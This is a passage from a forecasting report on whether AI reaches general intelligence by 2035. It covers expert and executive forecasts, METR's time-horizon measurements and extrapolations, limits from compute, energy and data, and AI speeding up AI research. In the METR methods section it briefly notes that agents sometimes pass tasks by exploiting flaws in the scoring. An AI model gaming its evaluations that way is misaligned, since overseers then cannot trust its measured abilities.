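The people who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. In January 2026, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would match Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years.

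These leaders see systems that most panelists don't, so their views carry information that a survey lacks. Their companies also benefit when investors believe in early dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on data centers are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so this spending is not independent confirmation. A company may also spend because it fears the consequences of a rival reaching general intelligence first, whatever date it expects.

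### Definitions or facts?

These dates differ partly because the definitions differ. "Minimal AGI" seems easier to reach than outperforming 90% of professionals in every desk job, so Legg and LEAP's median expert could both be right.

Hassabis's forecast is harder to reconcile with the LEAP panel's. He defines general intelligence as the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Few professionals at the 90th percentile could do that, so his standard is higher, yet his date is about two decades earlier than LEAP's median. Forecasts for TED-AI also combine a higher standard of performance with much earlier dates. Differences in definition can't explain these earlier dates, so the forecasters must disagree about the facts.

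Kokotajlo and Lifland work for the same employer and use the same definition and model, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Some of the gap came from the parameters they chose. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the rest to "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt that it would take longer. METR's report narrowed the gap more than further argument about definitions could have.

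New data can also shift a forecast by decades, even when the definition stays the same. The biological anchors report of 2020 estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparing it with the computation behind intelligence in nature. Epoch AI lists the report's results as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 47% by 2050, with a median of 2052. Sarma and colleagues found that later analyses using similar models with newer trends gave central estimates of around 2030.

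Sarma and colleagues trace the factual disagreement to three questions. The first is whether today's methods, given more data and computing power, are enough to reach AGI. The second is how quickly capabilities will rise once AI matches people on key cognitive tasks. The third is how fast AI will spread through the economy, which has little bearing on whether AGI exists by 2035 but matters a great deal for what AGI would do.

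People's forecasts for 2035 differ most clearly by whether they think today's methods can produce AGI. Those who think current methods are enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs some targeted inventions expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Not all skeptics rule out 2035. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, said in October 2024 that getting there would take "several years if not a decade", or until about 2034, although he warned that it could take much longer.

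Training runs costing $10 billion or more should help settle the matter. Both sides expect such models to score higher on benchmarks, so the useful test is how well the models handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long chains of steps. If performance there stays brittle despite the extra computing power, the case for new methods becomes much stronger.

### A forecast in tiers

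A forecast for a single threshold doesn't show how close AI might come to reaching it. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a blog post from around the end of 2025, instead gives probabilities for three levels. The lowest, "AGI-ish", is AI that is better than at least half of humans on more than 20% of economically meaningful tasks but needs people constantly involved. "Replacement level AGI" is better than more than 90% of people at more than 90% of tasks, including many physical ones, and human involvement in its work usually does more harm than good. Artificial superintelligence is better than all humans at everything.

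The post gives the chance of reaching each level by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. For AGI-ish systems the figures are 30%, 50% and 75%. For replacement-level AGI they are 15%, 30% and 40%, and for superintelligence 5%, 20% and 25%. Subtracting each level's figure from that of the level below shows where the most capable systems would be:

| Most capable systems | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
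|---|---|---|---|
| Below AGI-ish | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| AGI-ish | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Replacement-level AGI | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Superintelligence | 5% | 20% | 25% |

On these figures, AI has a 60% chance of falling short of replacement-level AGI at the end of 2035. An autonomous problem-solver would belong near the top of the AGI-ish row. It would be more independent than the systems described at that level, but too weak at too many tasks to reach the next level.

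The blogger considers the remaining obstacles to AGI-ish systems, mainly reliability and agency, to be engineering problems. Replacement-level AGI might need a breakthrough, because current systems don't learn from experience as people do and it isn't clear that training on text, images and video teaches them enough about the physical world. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the blogger will suspect that current methods have hit a limit. The blogger's estimate of the chance of replacement-level AGI therefore rises only from 30% by the end of 2030 to 40% by the end of 2035, which implies a one-in-seven chance that it arrives in those five years if it hasn't already.

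LEAP's experts spread the chance of general intelligence over a much longer period than the blogger does. Multiplying their answers together gives about a 20% chance by 2039, another 20% by 2050 and another 20% by 2065. If general intelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, the blogger would become much more confident that AI will fall short in 2035. The panel's view would change less, because the experts never expected much by 2030.

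The estimates for the lowest level already look too cautious. With supervision, public systems in December 2026 plausibly beat half of all people on a fifth of economically meaningful tasks, which the post gave only a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The estimates for replacement-level AGI are less obviously out of date, because they depend on doubts about learning and the physical world that recent progress in software and mathematics doesn't directly address.

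### The chance of a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out the possibility that governments or companies decide to hold AI back, which is one of the main reasons it might still fall short of AGI in 2035. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30% chance of an intervention that reliably delays it beyond that date. The overall chance of AGI is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and the chance of falling short rises from 20% to 44%.

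Foreign policy experts seem to doubt that governments will coordinate so closely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported in July 2026 that more than 80% of respondents expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Only 5% think domestic institutions will keep up with AI. Respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

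The survey gives no probability of AGI, and its respondents are split over who will be able to develop the most capable AI in 2035, which could happen either way with or without AGI. About 46% expect that only a few actors will be able to develop it, while 54% expect that dozens of states and other groups will. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks this split reflects a technical disagreement. People who expect progress to keep depending on more data and computing power expect the best systems to stay expensive, while the others expect breakthroughs to make them smaller and cheaper.

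### An estimate, and what it changes

The chance that AI still falls short of general intelligence at the end of 2035 is probably between a half and two-thirds, under a definition as demanding as LEAP's. This is a judgment based on crude arithmetic. The panel's answers imply about 86%, but the panelists gave them before METR's findings. The ceilings implied by Lifland and colleagues run from 35% to 65%, with a midpoint of 50%. Averaging 86% and 50% gives 68%, but the estimate should be lower because the 50% comes from ceilings. The possibility of a deliberate slowdown raises it slightly. Under a looser definition, such as matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, AI would be considerably less likely to fall short.

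Assuming that AGI has not arrived by 2035 should also lower expectations of the systems that do exist, because research is more likely to have stalled, or governments to have stepped in, in those futures. In the tiered forecast, AI is at least AGI-ish by the end of 2035 in 75% of all futures, but in only 58% of those without replacement-level AGI (35 out of 60). A forecaster who extends today's trends to 2035 and assumes they stop short of AGI will therefore tend to overestimate what AI systems will be able to do.

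## What does the growth in task length imply for 2035?

Forecasters who extend a trend to 2035 often use METR's time horizon. In early 2025 the best AI agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 they could do the same with tasks of up to 27 hours. If growth continued at its latest measured pace, the time horizon would exceed a human working life in 2030. Anyone who expects AI to fall short of general intelligence in 2035 must therefore expect growth to slow, or deny that the measure captures general ability.

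### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and software can score the results. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

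AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects a model to software that gives it tools, uses a small practice set to find and fix obvious faults, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs, because an agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. The curve relates the probability of success, P, to the logarithm of the task's length:

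P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve then gives it a 77% chance on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. Solving the same equation for P = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

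t₈₀ = H × 2^(−1.39/β)

For this agent that is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

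The last step is a trend across models. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ H = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1/b. A straight line through logarithms means exponential growth in hours.

### Results from 2025 to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024, perhaps every four months. The leading model in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour.

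In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but changing the tasks shortened the estimates for recent years. For models since 2023 the doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR considers the new set of tasks better, but thinks its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

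By spring the best models could do nearly every task on the list, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added much longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. It confirms that horizons are doubling faster than the original estimate of every seven months, but not that growth is still speeding up.

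### Extending the line to December 2035

If the horizon doubles every d months throughout the 109 months from November 2026 to December 2035, it would end at 27 hours × 2^(109/d). The table converts the results into working years of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2035 | 50% time horizon in December 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 30.3 | About 18 million working years |
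| 7 months (original 2025 result) | 15.6 | About 650 working years |
| 12 months | 9.1 | About 7 working years |
| 24 months | 4.5 | About 630 hours, or nearly 4 working months |

The top row should not be taken as a prediction. METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. It is hard to think of a coherent task that would take 18 million years. Human completion times also can't be measured for tasks longer than a working life, about 80,000 hours, because no individual could finish them. The horizon would pass that length in spring 2030 at the November pace, or in summer 2033 at the original one.

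The lower rows are easier to interpret. A seven-year project usually requires someone to learn as they go, remember early decisions and recover from mistakes. A system that completed half of all such projects, in every field, would have most of what people mean by general intelligence. So a forecaster who expects AI to fall short of general intelligence in 2035 can't just assume that the trend will slow slightly, because even a doubling time of a year, more than three times the latest figure, leads to seven-year projects.

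Unreliability may not explain the shortfall, even though a 50% success rate is low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, in which case requiring higher reliability only delays the dates. For the two-hour agent above, the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon, a lag of about 28 months at the November pace.

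That reassurance assumes that success rates follow a logistic curve, which approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. An agent that made a fatal mistake in 3% of its tasks, whatever their length, would have no 99% horizon. The 80% figures are only a partly independent check. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower an agent's estimated 80% horizon. Unreliability could therefore keep AI short of general intelligence for longer than METR's 50% and 80% trends suggest.

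### How sharply would growth have to slow?

No definition of AGI includes a time horizon, so any dividing line is arbitrary. Suppose the line is one working year. For systems to stay below it until December 2035, their horizon could double at most about six times, or once every 17.5 months on average. That doubling time is nearly five times the latest one and two and a half times the one METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

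Even if growth slows gradually, AI systems could handle very long tasks by 2035. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches about 340 working years by then. If each takes 20% longer, it reaches a little over 22 working years. If each takes 50% longer, it reaches about one and a half working years, with a single doubling by then taking more than three calendar years.

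There are reasons to expect some slowing. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but once it takes a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than the total. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, METR's results showed no slowdown, with the horizon still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Even if growth fell back to threefold a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, which is fast enough to take it well past a working year by 2035.

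METR favors an exponential because it fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown. The lack of a slowdown is a good reason not to report a ceiling, but it is only weak evidence that there isn't one. As METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data can then produce very different estimates of the ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to the January 2026 data. All four describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

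The forecast also covers more years than the data. METR's data begin with models from 2019, so extending the trend to 2035 means projecting nearly eight years of measurements another nine years ahead. The inputs that drive progress could change more in those nine years than they have so far. Forecasters can use the time-horizon data to work out how much progress would have to slow for a forecast to be right, but they need other evidence to judge whether such a slowdown is coming.

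### Does a long horizon mean general ability?

A forecaster could accept the trend and still expect AI to fall short of general intelligence, because METR mostly measures software work. METR partly agrees, saying that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, partly because its tasks suit someone with little background knowledge, such as a new hire, while most professionals draw on months or years of context. Its tasks are also cleaner than most work, which involves other people and has results that software can't score. Agents scored substantially lower when METR graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

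The essayist Nathan Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences between the test tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues had already listed. For example, agents in the tests don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and they rarely have to conserve a limited resource or face heavy penalties for a mistake. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample.

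Witkin's objections are good reasons not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of anybody's job. They are weaker against the long extrapolation, because a constant gap between benchmark and workplace performance only delays the result. If agents could handle only jobs a hundredth as long as METR's tasks, they would be about 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the November pace and just under four at the original one. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, but even a thousandfold gap is only about ten doublings.

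A forecaster who rejects this conclusion has to argue that time horizons outside software grow more slowly, not just that they start lower. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (mid-2025) found a similar trend in aggregate across benchmarks that included science questions, computer use and self-driving. However, it described individual results as noisy and much of the data as weaker than in the original study. Most of those benchmarks also have clear right answers, so they are a limited test of messy work.

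More recent evidence gives the skeptics better support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models did worse on the November update's judgment tasks than on coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% unaided success rate for the company's agents on research tasks of only two to four hours. The skeptics' case depends on the widening gap that Naam reports between workplace results and the benchmark, because a widening gap means slower growth.

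This position gets harder to defend as agents complete longer tasks. An agent can finish a two-hour programming task with narrow skills and no lasting memory, but a project of several years also involves planning, learning new tools and working out what users want. An agent that could do all this alone would already have many of the abilities that the skeptic thinks it lacks, unless the project came with automatic tests thorough enough for it to succeed by trial and error.

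### How large are the measurement errors?

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are uncertain, especially for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent succeeded on most tasks, so the fitted curve falls to 50% at a length where METR had few tasks. A handful of different results could therefore move that point a long way. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for five of those.

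Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. With 14 long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon, and with 31 it was 2.3 times. *How to game the METR plot* also criticizes the small pool, arguing that 14 prompts dominated the discussion of AI in 2025 and that, because their topics are public, a company could train its models for them, perhaps without meaning to.

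Statistical choices matter more when most tasks are too easy for the model being tested. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

These errors matter little for 2035 unless they change the rate of growth. The two ends of the Opus 4.6 interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the November pace. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven would make the projected 2035 horizon more than 25,000 times shorter.

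*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect that rate. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, even when it has timed only a few people or relied on an estimate. Carrying the uncertainty in these lengths through the whole calculation widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people give up on is probably longer than the successful times suggest.

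The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, which shifts the line on the logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can test without more data. Those people would have finished the harder tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the long tasks would look too short and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

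This is reassuring about the past rate, but it covers only errors in the human times, and METR's January revision changed the rate by more than 10% just by changing the tasks. Compounding also magnifies small errors in the doubling time. A doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months reduces the result for 2035 from 18 million working years to 2.6 million, and one 10% shorter raises it to about 180 million. These differences hardly affect the argument about AGI, but they are another reason to ignore the exact figures.

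### A scale without equal units

A more basic objection is that the speed of AI progress may have no numerical value. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. Test scores can rank people or models without showing how far apart they are. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but isn't 50% better.

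Equal steps in hours need not be equal steps in ability, even though an hour is always the same length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If hours measured ability directly, the gain between those two models would be larger than the gain from all earlier AI research. Lewis treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the scale.

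Using logarithms removes the absurdity, but the choice of a logarithmic scale needs justification. Lewis finds that a model's measured horizon is roughly 10^(k × S), where S is its total score on METR's tasks and k is a constant, so a steady rise in the score produces exponential growth in hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen almost linearly. Lewis regards the charts of the horizon and the index as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, even though progress looks much more dramatic in the first. Both charts show faster progress from 2024, but he doubts that they confirm each other. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so changes in the tests could have produced the same bend in both charts.

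*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides direct evidence that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. It re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 (about three and a half minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 (about an hour), so some of the apparent acceleration in those years was probably an effect of the scale.

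The easy stretch can't explain the later growth. Task length rose from one hour to 27 hours in the 21 months to November 2026, doubling about every 4.4 months, all in the range where Fithian found that difficulty does rise roughly with the logarithm of time. The comparison is crude because METR changed its tasks in between, but rapid growth clearly continued on the harder part of the scale.

METR chose human time because people can interpret it, and Lewis's criticism doesn't undermine its use for describing what a system can do now. Whether an agent can complete a 40-hour job is a factual question, and answering it doesn't require equal units of ability. Extrapolation, however, assumes that moving from a month to a year will be about as hard for AI as moving from an hour to half a day, since both are roughly twelvefold increases. No data exist on that yet. The longer tasks could include another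 easy stretch or a much harder one. Lewis's argument therefore gives reason to doubt the fast rows of the table without supporting the slow ones.

### Week-long jobs

The trend is more useful for a modest target. The worked specification earlier in the report requires an 80% success rate on jobs of 8 to 40 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching 40 hours would take about 3.7 more doublings. Even if each took two years, almost seven times the latest doubling time, the horizon would reach 40 hours in autumn 2033. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If they are ten times too long, the target needs seven doublings, and a doubling time of 16 months would still meet it by the end of 2035.

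AI agents will therefore probably be able to complete week-long software jobs with checkable results by 2035, even if progress slows a great deal. The specification is harder to meet, because its jobs come from ten occupations and experienced practitioners judge the results.

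## Can computing power, energy, data and money sustain progress to 2035?

Some forecasters project the inputs to AI and then infer what AI will be able to do. The main inputs are computing power, the electricity and chips behind it, training data, money and research. A forecast that AI will still fall short of AGI in 2035 requires progress to slow, and these projections help judge whether that is likely. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can probably keep growing about fourfold a year until around 2030, but almost certainly not until 2035. It is much less clear whether better software, which AI increasingly helps to write, will make up for the slower growth in compute.

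### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and arrived at this one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B are constants, and the estimates for α and β were 0.34 and 0.28.

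Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. As the compute budget grows, a developer gets the lowest loss, L, by increasing N and D in about equal proportion. The avoidable loss, L − E, where E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, then shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what remains.

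Software matters too. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third of the calculation is worth as much as three times the hardware. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls such improvements "compute multipliers", a term she takes from Anthropic, and combines them with hardware in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

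*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency nearly triples each year. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about twelvefold.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

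According to 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research organization, training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's most detailed projection, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimates the largest possible training run in 2030 under each of four limits. Its chip estimate is in units of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

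| Limit | Assumed for 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread across US data centers | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^31 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the training system | Each training step takes a minimum time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

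Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and roughly what fourfold annual growth would produce by then. For power, they assumed that a company can split one training run among distant sites with fast connections between them. For chips, they relied on manufacturers' plans to expand advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and for data, they counted images, video and audio as well as text.

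Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) estimates that continued progress will also require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which AI companies' revenue could support if it kept growing at recent rates. So far it has grown faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. A few months of growth at that rate are weak evidence about 2030, let alone 2035, but money was not the tightest limit on progress in 2026.

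### Power and memory in 2026

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold growth back. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

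Going from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours in five years means growth of about 16% a year. Training compute can grow much faster than that for a while, because chips become more efficient and a company can devote a larger share of its power to its biggest model. Both sources of growth are limited, and the second can't continue once the biggest model uses all of the company's power.

Memory chips are scarce too. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports, citing the market researcher IDC, that supply agreements and committed AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. So far phone and computer buyers have borne much of the cost, since AI companies can outbid them. But if AI already takes half of the supply, its share can at most double, and any growth beyond that has to come from new factories or more efficient designs.

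### Nine years of growth

If training compute grew fourfold every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035, it would increase by a factor of 4^9, or about 262,000. If growth slowed to twofold a year after 2030, the factor would be 4^4 × 2^5, or about 8,200.

Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 draws 300 megawatts, costs $1 billion and uses 30 trillion tokens. Assume that each year chips do 40% more calculation per unit of energy and 30% more per dollar, which is close to recent rates. Assume also that training runs stay the same length and that data grows with the square root of compute, which follows if parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate.

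| Largest training run at the end of 2035 | Fourfold growth throughout | Fourfold to 2030, then twofold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to the end of 2026 | 262,000 times | 8,200 times |
| Power | 3,800 gigawatts | 120 gigawatts |
| Cost | $25 trillion | $770 billion |
| Data | 15 quadrillion tokens | 2.7 quadrillion tokens |

The faster path would need more electricity for one model than the whole world now uses on average. Longer runs and simpler arithmetic might cut that to a fifth, which would still be more than the United States uses. Without a radically better kind of chip, fourfold growth will end before 2035. Even the slower path would take about as much power as the International Energy Agency expects all data centers to use in 2030. That is expensive but plausible, so twofold growth after 2030 seems a reasonable upper guess.

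A hardware slowdown of this size would slow AI less than the table suggests, because algorithms would still be improving. If they kept improving threefold each year, effective compute would grow about 160 million times on the slower path, compared with five billion times on the faster one. Annual growth in effective compute would fall from twelvefold to sixfold after 2030, a reduction of only 28% on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons slowed in proportion, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about five. Even if physical compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be about eight months, much shorter than the 17.5-month average that would delay year-long tasks until December 2035.

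Limits on power and chips are therefore not enough to keep AI short of general intelligence, unless they slow software progress too. They would probably slow it somewhat, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

### From compute to abilities

This method is weakest at the step from compute to a named ability. Scaling laws predict loss, but nobody has a law that predicts from loss whether a model can audit a company or manage a building project. In the example above, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that extra hardware alone would remove 85% of the avoidable loss on the faster path and 75% on the slower one. No one knows which professional tasks, if any, a model could do with 85% of that loss removed but not with 75%. The formula also may not hold that far beyond the experiments it is based on.

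Loss also misses much of the recent improvement in models because it doesn't capture gains made after the initial training, such as those behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For that reason, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measured performance using a hypothetical panel of experts, who would judge how much different models are worth economically, instead of text prediction. This is closer to what people want to know, but it makes the method partly circular, because effective compute then includes a judgment of what models can do and is no longer an independent input for predicting it.

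The same inputs can also yield more or less capability over time. Epoch AI found that capabilities rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as before, though the several possible causes are hard to separate. A projection based on the older relationship would have been too low, and one based on the newer relationship could be too high if the gains from reasoning training run out.

More compute doesn't improve every ability either. On the ten-ability test, GPT-5 far outscored GPT-4 in mathematics but still got zero for storing memories. A forecast based on inputs treats progress as one quantity, so it can't show whether a system in 2035 will still have a gap like that.

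Converting a general score into a task length adds another error. Naam cites task lengths inferred from models' overall benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

The data estimates have a similar weakness, because tokens differ in what a model can learn from them. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares today's models to students who have learned mostly from textbooks. In science and invention, people eventually have to collect new observations, and if AI has to run physical experiments to keep improving, it will improve more slowly. The post adds that no such slowdown had appeared by late 2025. One may still appear first in the fields where AI is now weakest, because feedback is slower and more expensive in a biology laboratory than in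 software or mathematics.

### AI's contribution to AI research

AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though. The best evidence on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led many forecasters to revise their AGI dates.

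METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings Zvi quotes. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no serious limit on progress over the next 12 months from algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. But its view of these limits changed several times as more information arrived, and it has little confidence in this finding.

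Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time, and investors might welcome news of fast progress.

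Still, METR made its own estimate from the private data. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's figure was 1.97, just under two, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic has since told investors in a filing that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as two years of progress in one.

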